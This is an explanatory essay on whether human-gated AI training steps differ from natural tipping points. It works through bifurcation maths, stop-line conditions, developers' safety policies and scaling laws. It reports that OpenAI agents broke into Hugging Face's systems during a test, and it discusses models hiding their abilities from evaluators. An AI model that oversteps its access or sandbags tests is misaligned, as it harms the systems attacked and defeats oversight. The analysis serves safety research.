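# Whether human-gated training steps make AI thresholds unlike natural tipping points

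## What are a tipping point, a threshold and a gated training run?

A tipping point, or threshold, is a level of some driving quantity beyond which a system changes abruptly or begins to change by its own momentum. Ecologists apply the idea to shallow lakes, which can stay clear while nutrients build up in them and then turn murky. Climate scientists apply it to ice sheets and ocean currents. In the debate over advanced AI, people use the idea to warn that a long run of harmless models may teach us little about the next one. Some optimists reply that AI capability, unlike the state of a lake, rises through separate training runs. People choose whether to start each run, can test the resulting model, and can decline to release it.

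### A system with a threshold

Two quantities describe the natural case. The state is the thing that finally changes, such as the murkiness of a lake. The control parameter is the slowly changing quantity that pushes the system towards its threshold, such as the lake's nutrient load. The threshold is a value of the control parameter. One short equation holds all of this:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state, r is the control parameter, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero, which at r = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. A system at −1 or 1 returns there after a small push, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. A system at 0 is like a ball on the hilltop between the two valleys, and even the smallest push sends it rolling away.

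Suppose the system rests in the lower valley and r slowly rises. The valley floor moves up from x = −1 and the hilltop moves down from x = 0 until they merge at x ≈ −0.58, when r reaches 2/(3√3), about 0.385. Past that value the lower resting state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper one, near 1.15. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The lower resting state moves by only 0.42 before the merger, but x then moves by 1.73 with hardly any further change in r. Bringing r back to 0.38 does not undo the jump, because the upper resting state persists until r falls to −0.385.

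As the system approaches the threshold, it recovers more slowly from small pushes, which is called critical slowing down. Let x* be the resting state and ε a small push away from it. Putting x* + ε into the equation and dropping the terms in ε² and ε³ gives dε/dt = (1 − 3x*²)ε, so the push fades exponentially at a rate of 3x*² − 1. That recovery rate is 2 at r = 0, about 0.86 at r = 0.3, and zero at the threshold. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold, and show the same fall in the recovery rate to zero, in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, their review of tipping in the Earth system.

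| r | Lower resting state | Recovery rate | Correlation between readings one time unit apart | Height of the hill between the valleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.025 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.0003 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers can seldom push an ice sheet to see how fast it recovers, but weather and other small disturbances push it all the time. As recovery slows, each reading of the state becomes more like the one before it (the correlation column above), and the fluctuations grow larger. Early-warning signals use these two changes. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) found the rising correlation ahead of eight abrupt climate shifts in records of the distant past.

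Predicting a date from such a trend is harder. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. Extending a line through the squared rates at r = 0 and r = 0.3 puts the threshold at about 0.37, while doing the same with the unsquared rates puts it at about 0.52, well past the real threshold. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, extrapolate the square for that reason, but caution that even a very good fit to a long past trend does not guarantee that the trend continues to the threshold. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulated a system with two valleys a hundred times. His method detected the approaching fold in every run, but its estimates of the fold's location varied widely, and when the alarm came early the estimate was far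 below the true value.

### Drift, noise and speed

A system can also tip without a slow drift across a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) proposed the classification that most of the field now uses. In B-tipping (for bifurcation), the control parameter drifts past a value where the resting state loses its stability. In N-tipping (for noise), random shocks tip the system. In R-tipping (for rate), the system tips because a change is too fast. These mechanisms can combine in one system.

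In tipping by shocks, a large enough disturbance, or an unlucky series of small ones, carries x over the hill while the lower valley still exists, so r never has to reach 0.385. The expected wait for such an escape depends exponentially on the height of the hill, which shrinks much sooner than the recovery rate does. At r = 0.3, the recovery rate is still 43 per cent of its starting value, but the hill is only a tenth of its starting height. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, give the general law for a fold, in which the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the fold and the height of the hill falls with the 3/2 power of that distance. Someone who monitors only the recovery rate can therefore underestimate the risk of escape. The abrupt warmings of the last ice age may be a real example. Ditlevsen and Johnsen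 (2010), in *Tipping points*, analysed an ice-core record, ruled out drift across a bifurcation, and concluded that the warmings were probably noise-induced and so had "very limited predictability".

A system can also tip because a control parameter changes too fast, even if no value of that parameter is dangerous in itself. Ashwin and colleagues give the example dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where μ is a fixed positive number and the control parameter λ rises at a steady speed v. For every fixed value of λ, the system has a stable resting state with the same recovery rate, 2√μ. But the resting state moves as λ changes, and once v exceeds μ, the system can no longer keep up and x grows without limit. Similarly, the simple global temperature model that Fang and colleagues use, when run with identical start and end conditions, tips only if the rate of change exceeds a critical value of about 0.175.

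Only tipping by drift gives the classical warning, because critical slowing down requires a system to stay close to a resting state that is losing stability. Tipping by shock or speed can happen without that loss. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) tested the usual indicators on simulations of tipping by speed and found that correlation and variance rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that did not. Their own indicator separated the two groups better, but it needs a record of the control parameter as well as the state.

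Even when a system drifts toward a threshold, warning signals are not always reliable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) examines measurements that mix a variable that is losing stability with one that remains stable. Fluctuations in the stable variable can hide the signal until the system is very near the threshold, so the absence of a signal does not rule out an approaching transition. False alarms also occur. Chekroun and Lucarini describe a system in which the variance rises a thousandfold and the correlation reaches 0.9997 although no threshold is near.

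Field data support the theorists' caution. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honeybee colonies. Models of these colonies do contain the kind of transition that should slow recovery. In the paper's simulations, reliable detection took more frequent measurements over a longer period than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the expected temperature trends appeared but barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better.

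### How a developer makes a frontier model in 2026

In the AI case, the control parameter is training effort, meaning the computing time, data and engineering that a developer puts into a model. This effort comes in training runs, each a bounded period of computing that produces a new model or a new version of one. That differs from the equation, where critical slowing down can be detected when r rises slowly. If r went from 0 to 0.4 in one step, nobody would take a reading in the region where recovery slows, and any warning would have to come from elsewhere. Developers rely on gates, points at which people use a test to decide whether to start, continue, use or release a model.

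GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company has described many of its decisions. The process starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until it predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text and other data as well as it can. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, put the number of chips behind Astra at more than 100,000, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. The earliest decision is whether to commit those chips. It is also the decision with the least direct evidence behind it, because the model does not exist yet and managers have to rely on smaller runs and earlier models. During the run, engineers save copies of the network at intervals and can stop at any of them. Between those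 points, capability rises without anyone approving each increment.

Not every version of a model needs its own pretraining run. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as neither a modification nor a fine-tune (an existing model given further training) of an earlier model, and applies the same account of the training data to all later releases in Astra's lifecycle. One expensive run can therefore be the basis for a series of cheaper ones, and the developer can decide separately whether to start each run and whether to release the result.

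Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grading procedure scores each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Many of these tasks require the model to run code and use tools, so developers must decide how much of the outside world it can reach during training. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and then judged workload by workload which could safely resume. It also paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when, as OpenAI reports, it restarted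 a large one under new safety and security requirements. So people can stop a run partway as well as decline to begin it. But Astra is also the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to the limits its developer has set. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. This is a gate on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. The overview also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour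 as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers use results like these to help decide whether to go further, but they also produce the results themselves.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. In early August it judged that the model might reach the highest cybersecurity level in its own rules, and Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company was delaying the release. During testing, Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws and linked them into one attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI used the delay to add safeguards, and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The rest of the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI decided on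 each expansion of access separately. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also narrow access again, but it gives up that option if it publishes the network's internal numbers for others to copy.

### The named threshold and the dangerous one

Developers usually base a gate's criterion on a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer or a law has named in advance as requiring stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the cybersecurity level that delayed Astra, which OpenAI calls Critical. A model reaches this level if, with suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing it from stage to stage. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. After it crossed the threshold, OpenAI isolated it, monitored it more closely and restricted access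 to it, then released it.

The danger threshold is the actual level of ability at which serious harm becomes possible. Nobody knows what that level is, so nobody writes it down in advance. It also depends on things outside the model, such as who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well other people have defended their systems, so the threshold can move while the model stays the same. A developer may set its named threshold below the level it believes to be dangerous and stop there, leaving the gap between the two as a safety buffer. The buffer is real only if the danger threshold is actually above the named one.

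The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that models below the Critical capability level can still be dangerous. Astra, the first model at that level, took no part in the break-in, so the models that did were below Critical. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and believes, based on later testing, that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the same models would have been much less dangerous with the safeguards on, even though their assigned capability level was the same.

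No one has shown that AI capability follows the fold equation, but capability can rise smoothly and still cross a danger threshold, the point at which some attack first becomes feasible. The closest AI counterpart to a fold would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces more capable AI models, because gains in capability would then drive further gains.

For both kinds of threshold, a safe record shows only that the threshold lies above the highest level reached so far. Unless a large shock tips the system early, nothing goes badly wrong below the threshold, so the record can look the same whether the threshold is close or far away.

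## What is the argument that gated steps make AI different, and when does it hold?

Optimists about AI can accept that a safe record reveals little. They argue that developers don't have to rely on the record, because they can examine each new model before anyone outside depends on it. Their full argument has five premises.

1. Capability rises in separate steps. A developer gets a more capable model by carrying out a training run, and its existing models do not become more capable by themselves in the meantime.
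2. People choose each step. A run begins only when a company commits chips, money and staff to it.
3. People can test each new model before it reaches the outside world.
4. People can withhold a bad result. They can keep the model in the laboratory, train it further or delete it.
5. Each step is small compared with the distance to danger.

If all this is true, a developer who tests after every step will see signs of danger in time to stop. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra fits much of this description. Most of the dispute is about the claim that the steps are small, which is harder to check because it compares the size of a step with the distance to the threshold, and nobody has measured that distance.

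### The case for small steps, and the replies

In an early statement of its plans, OpenAI proposed releasing less powerful systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. It also warned that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and said it expected the final stages to go fast even after a slow start.

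In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would leap from toy problems to world-changing ones, but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came as a leap, developers could only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than those systems seemed to need. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a language model that it at first declined to release in full in 2019. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the one already in use, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment.

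In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two writers outside OpenAI made the strongest case they could for that path, though they did not fully accept it. They argue that a sudden jump in capability could outpace existing safeguards. With small jumps, developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. If a test uncovers a dangerous ability, the leading companies can agree to slow down before anyone releases a truly dangerous system. The writers also argue against waiting too long between steps, because computing power can build up without being used for larger runs, which researchers call a compute overhang. A developer who finally uses all of it may get a much bigger jump than a series of smaller runs would have produced.

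In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect small steps. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. By this reasoning, a model that can nearly do something harmful should appear before one that can do it. But Christiano also expects an AI slightly short of extreme intelligence to bring military capabilities almost as great, so the earlier model could already be dangerous. His "slow takeoff" is also fast by ordinary standards. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period, and doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. Because this definition concerns the whole economy, it leaves open how far one model may jump beyond the last.

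In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response, which represents its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, points out that AI forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend. A trend can be smooth and still very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, with the change starting within a few years, and the author argues that being able to predict an upheaval on that scale does not make people safer. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast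 that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He said some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from anything it had released before, and he was not convinced by the company's argument that the differences are small.

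Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already made a more basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could make AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the "first critical try", the first time people run a system at a dangerous level of ability, when a failure may leave nobody able to try again. For decades, researchers built neural networks with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid before they discovered and adopted a simpler function, max(x, 0), which works much better. Yudkowsky expects people to face the critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids, because they will not yet have found the simple methods that hold up in practice.

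Small steps do allow any number of tries below the dangerous level, and people learn from them. The objection therefore depends on how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

### The case from human choice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his argument less on the size of the steps than on the people who take them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks people can change the risk, which depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes people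 can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also wants the law to provide more gates. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, which dates the essay to 30 November 2026, lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block training, internal use or release, and that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching gains in safety. The essay gives no values for those thresholds. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in an earlier essay, from September, for gaining an extra year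 or two before models reach "critical levels of capability", but he gave no figure for those levels either.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the promise to stop because he found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. This matters because a company can keep such a promise only if it can recognise when it should stop.

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* raised a different problem, arguing that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A developer chooses how many chips to use and for how long, but learns only afterwards how capable the resulting model is. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a human gate in a 2015 blog post that MIRI quotes. Under his proposal, self-improving software past a certain checkpoint would need a person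 to intervene before each new iteration. Altman doubted that this would prevent anything beyond accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link.

### What control over the steps settles

In the tipping equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, a person can control every change in r and still tip the system. Suppose they raise r by 0.1 at a time, letting the system settle and checking the result after each step. At 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 the system stays in its lower valley. At 0.4 it jumps to the upper one, near x = 1.16, because the lower valley disappeared at r = 0.385. Steps of 0.01 would have led to the same jump at 0.39.

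Gating training steps determines who moves the control parameter and how fast, but not where the threshold lies or how sharp the change beyond it is.

Unlike the person in this example, an AI developer has a new model in the laboratory before it affects the world. The managers of a lake would be in the same position if they could add the next load of nutrients to a sealed copy of the lake, and leave the real one alone if the copy turned murky. This is the strongest part of the optimists' argument. How well it holds depends on how closely the test resembles real use and on whether the test itself can do harm, as OpenAI's cybersecurity test did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A laboratory test measures what a model can do in a limited time with the developer's own prompts and tools, while many more people outside the laboratory have more time and other tools.

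### Two conditions for a safe stop

Whether a stopping rule leaves enough room depends on five quantities. All of them fit on one scale, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. It helps to count distances in doublings, so 20 hours to 40 is one doubling and 20 to 80 is two. Half a doubling multiplies the hours by the square root of two, about 1.41.

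- T is the danger threshold.
- B is the stop line, the measured level at which the developer has decided to stop.
- e is the ability that the developer's tests fail to bring out, so a model that measures M can really do M + e.
- s is the jump that the next training run adds.
- g is the gain that other people add after release, by building scaffolding around the model or finding better ways to use it.

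Take first a model that the developer trains and then holds back. The developer keeps training as long as its latest model measures below B. The real ability of that model can be almost as high as B + e. The next run adds s, so the new model can come close to B + e + s, and it already exists when the developer first tests it. If it then measures B or more, the developer withholds it. The new model is still below the danger threshold only if

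B + e + s < T

A model that the developer releases has already measured below B, so its real ability on the day of release is less than B + e. Other people then add g, and the release is safe if

B + e + g < T

The release condition leaves out the jump s because the developer tests the finished model before releasing it, and the training condition leaves out the later gain g because outsiders cannot build on a model they do not have. The developer's own staff can build on an unreleased model, so a developer that uses one internally has to include part of g in the training condition.

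An example with invented numbers shows how much room this takes. Suppose T is 160 hours (about four working weeks), the tests miss half a doubling, the next run adds one, and other people add two after release. The training line is then one and a half doublings below T, which is 160 divided by 2.83, or about 57 hours. The release line is two and a half doublings below T, or about 28 hours. The table shows what happens to models on either side of these lines.

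| Measured level (hours) | Real ability | Highest level after the next run | Highest level after release | What the developer can safely do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 57 | 113 | Train a successor and release |
| 28 | 40 | 79 | 158 | Train a successor and release |
| 40 | 57 | 113 | 226 | Train a successor but not release |
| 56 | 79 | 158 | 317 | Train a successor but not release |
| 80 | 113 | 226 | 453 | Neither |

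In this example the developer has to stop releasing models at 28 hours, less than a fifth of the level it believes to be dangerous. It cannot sell the models it trains over the next doubling, from 28 hours to 57. Every extra doubling in e halves both lines. An extra doubling in s halves only the training line, and one in g halves only the release line. The developer also has to use the largest plausible value of each quantity, because a typical value leaves no margin for an unusual run. If the run after a 56-hour model adds two doublings instead of one, the new model reaches 317 hours, almost twice T, before anybody has tested it.

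Determining how large e, s and g are in practice requires evidence. The two conditions only specify how much the developer must know before it can call a buffer safe.

Amodei's point about human choice applies to the other side of the inequality, because safeguards and better defences can raise T. One extra doubling in T would double both lines, to 113 and 57 hours. But the gain lasts only as long as the safeguards do. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that anyone who obtained a model could almost certainly remove the refusals trained into it for less than 1 per cent of what the model cost to train. A stolen model therefore has a lower T than the same model on its developer's servers.

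Developers can choose B, but T depends on the model and the world around it. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls capability a proxy for risk and cautions that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after release. A developer could define its limit by risk instead, as a probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators do this, but they have data on past failures. AI developers have little such data, and their systems may fail in new ways.

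Miles Brundage's 2025 complaint about OpenAI is about where the stop line should be. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI had misrepresented its caution over GPT-2. By his account, as Nolan reports it, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, and nobody's caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive in a leap. He feared that the company was now setting a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". In the notation above, waiting for such evidence puts B close to T. That leaves almost no buffer, so whatever the tests miss or other people add later carries the model past the threshold.

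Stopping can also make the next step larger. If a company pauses while its stock of chips grows, and then uses the whole stock in one run, s may exceed the value for which it designed its buffer. This compute overhang directly affects the training condition. A developer can limit the problem by restarting with a run of the old size. OpenAI once suggested that the most advanced developers agree to a similar limit, on how fast the compute used for new models grows. A common limit would matter because the conditions have to hold for every developer that can get near T, so one company's low stop line does not help much if another company's is high.

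### An early attempt at a buffer

Anthropic tried to build such a buffer in September 2023. Its policy defined AI safety levels, each with its own capability threshold, and promised stricter safeguards at each higher level. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. The policy aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements from further training and new tools.

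A fourfold increase is two doublings, and a sixfold increase is about 2.6. If warning signs first appeared in the tests at one-sixth of the level of concern, and the next test came after a fourfold increase, a factor of 1.5 would remain to cover mistakes. Anthropic explained that the larger buffer would let training continue safely during testing.

This policy treats separate steps as a source of danger, whereas optimists count them as a reason for confidence. Models come in discrete sizes, and testing them halfway through training takes effort, so a company that means to stop just short of a threshold may overshoot it. Testing during a run makes the relevant jump smaller. If a run multiplies effective compute by sixteen, testing only at the end leaves one jump of four doublings, while also testing in the middle splits it into two jumps of two doublings. But the policy acknowledges that a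 half-trained model may perform below its potential because it hasn't gone through the later stages of training. Testing more often can thus reduce s and increase e.

The sixfold buffer was a target rather than a measured distance. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear how much scaling up would make a model a serious catastrophic risk, and that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. The buffer also ended at a threshold that Anthropic had defined, which may not be the same as T. And because the buffer was defined in terms of computing power, it corresponds to a known distance in ability only if ability rises predictably with computing power.

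In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead ask developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic does not commit to following all of these recommendations unless its competitors do the same.

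### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the worked example, the developer knew T. Suppose instead that T is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten doublings, and that each training run adds one doubling. The first run has a 1 in 10 chance of crossing T. After five safe runs, T must lie in one of the five remaining doublings, so the sixth run has a 1 in 5 chance of crossing it. After k safe runs, the chance is 1/(10 − k), so if the first nine runs are safe, the tenth is certain to cross T.

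Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 50% chance that the next ten doublings contain a threshold. The chance that the next run crosses T is then 1 in 20. That chance still rises with each safe run, though more slowly, while the chance that T lies anywhere in the remaining doublings falls.

| Safe runs so far | Chance that the next run crosses T, if T is certainly in the ten doublings | The same chance, if the odds are even | Chance that T is in the doublings left, if the odds were even |
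|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 3 |
| 9 | Certain | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |

So safe runs can make it reasonable to grow more confident that the whole stretch is harmless, even as each new run becomes riskier than the one before. Under a third assumption, that every doubling carries the same 1-in-10 risk regardless of earlier results, five safe runs don't change the risk of the next one. We can't tell from the safe runs which assumption is right.

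All these calculations assume a developer who continues whatever the tests show. Amodei's objection to the dice applies to them, since a developer who learns something from each model can stop before reaching T. But merely dividing the scale-up into smaller runs does not provide that learning. Under the first assumption, the chance of crossing T somewhere in the first five doublings is 1 in 2, whether the developer completes them in five runs or fifty.

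Smaller runs reduce the overshoot. The first model past T overshoots it by half a step on average, which is half a doubling if each run adds a full doubling and a twentieth of a doubling if each run adds a tenth. This helps if harm grows gradually beyond T, because the first harmful model then does limited damage and people can respond, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. It helps much less if the first crossing does irreversible damage, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind. Iterative deployment depends especially on the first harms being mild, because it relies on public use to reveal them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. OpenAI allows for such cases, in which it might test in controlled settings or release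 a system only to trusted users.

Small steps have a larger benefit if some warning comes before T. Suppose a particular test result always appears w doublings ahead of the threshold. The developer can stop when it sees that result, which amounts to setting B = T − w. Putting this into the two conditions gives

w > e + s for a model that the developer trains and holds back

w > e + g for a model that it releases

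T no longer appears in either, so the developer doesn't need to know where the danger begins, only that the warning comes far enough ahead of it. With the invented numbers, the warning must come more than one and a half doublings ahead for training and more than two and a half for release. If it came only one doubling ahead, the tests would miss half of that interval. A run that added a whole doubling would then have an even chance of skipping the other half, in which case the developer would see no warning until it had a dangerous model.

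The dispute over small steps is therefore mostly about w. Christiano's slightly worse version could serve as the warning, but if it is almost as powerful as the real thing, the warning may come late. MIRI's reply to OpenAI raises a related problem. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help work out how to keep AI safe, which means that models must become good enough to help before they become able to cause a catastrophe. According to the reply, nobody knows where those two levels lie, how far apart they are, or whether they differ in any way that matters.

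The distance probably varies with the type of danger. Developers can measure a model's ability to carry out part of a cyberattack before a later model can carry out all of it. They may have less to measure if a model misleads its testers. In 2023 Anthropic raised the possibility that a misaligned model at a higher safety level could be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. In that case e grows as the model approaches T. If a training run adds one doubling to the model's real ability and one to what the tests miss, the measured level stays the same and the developer has no reason to stop.

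## How predictable is the jump from one model to the next?

To set a safe stop line, a developer needs an upper estimate of s, the ability that the next training run will add. Developers can forecast very well how accurately a new model will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do with that accuracy, which is the forecast they need to estimate s.

### Loss falls smoothly

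During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Researchers average these losses over text that was not in the training data.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the average loss L follows a power law in the computing power C that goes into training:

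L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The gains are small but very regular, so a developer can fit the curve to small training runs and extend it to a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

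OpenAI also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. Other abilities were harder to forecast. In one test, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given its odds, whatever its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The jump is hard to predict partly because the loss is an average over everything in the text, most of it ordinary spelling, grammar and fact. Suppose one token in 100,000 requires arithmetic, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 10 to 100 per cent. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002, which nobody could see on a loss curve.

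### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

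Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models mostly because of how the tests are scored. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. Adding more test questions showed that even the small versions did better than chance. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by scoring them harshly.

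Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success on each step (p) | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

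As p, the chance of completing each step, rises from 0.90 to 0.99, success on the 20-step task goes from 12 to 82 per cent. On a 100-step task, the same improvement brings success only to 37 per cent, and most of the rise comes as p goes above 0.99. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with p = 0.80 that attempts the 20-step task 50 times will more likely than not fail every time, so its measured success rate may be zero.

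A tester who scored each step separately could predict the jump, but would need to know in advance which steps a dangerous task involves. Real steps also differ in difficulty and depend on one another, and a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes does better than p^20. Schaeffer and colleagues give developers a reason to look for smoother measures, but an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with software for breaking into a server, which either gets in or fails.

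Later research has made some forecasts easier by showing that, for models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several standard tests follows a simple power law, much as the loss does. Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast, because each stage of converting a model's raw probabilities into right or wrong answers weakens the link with scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, even under smooth scoring rules. If that holds widely, a developer who already knew the value for an ability could use loss to predict when it would appear.

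### Which measures rise smoothly

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before.

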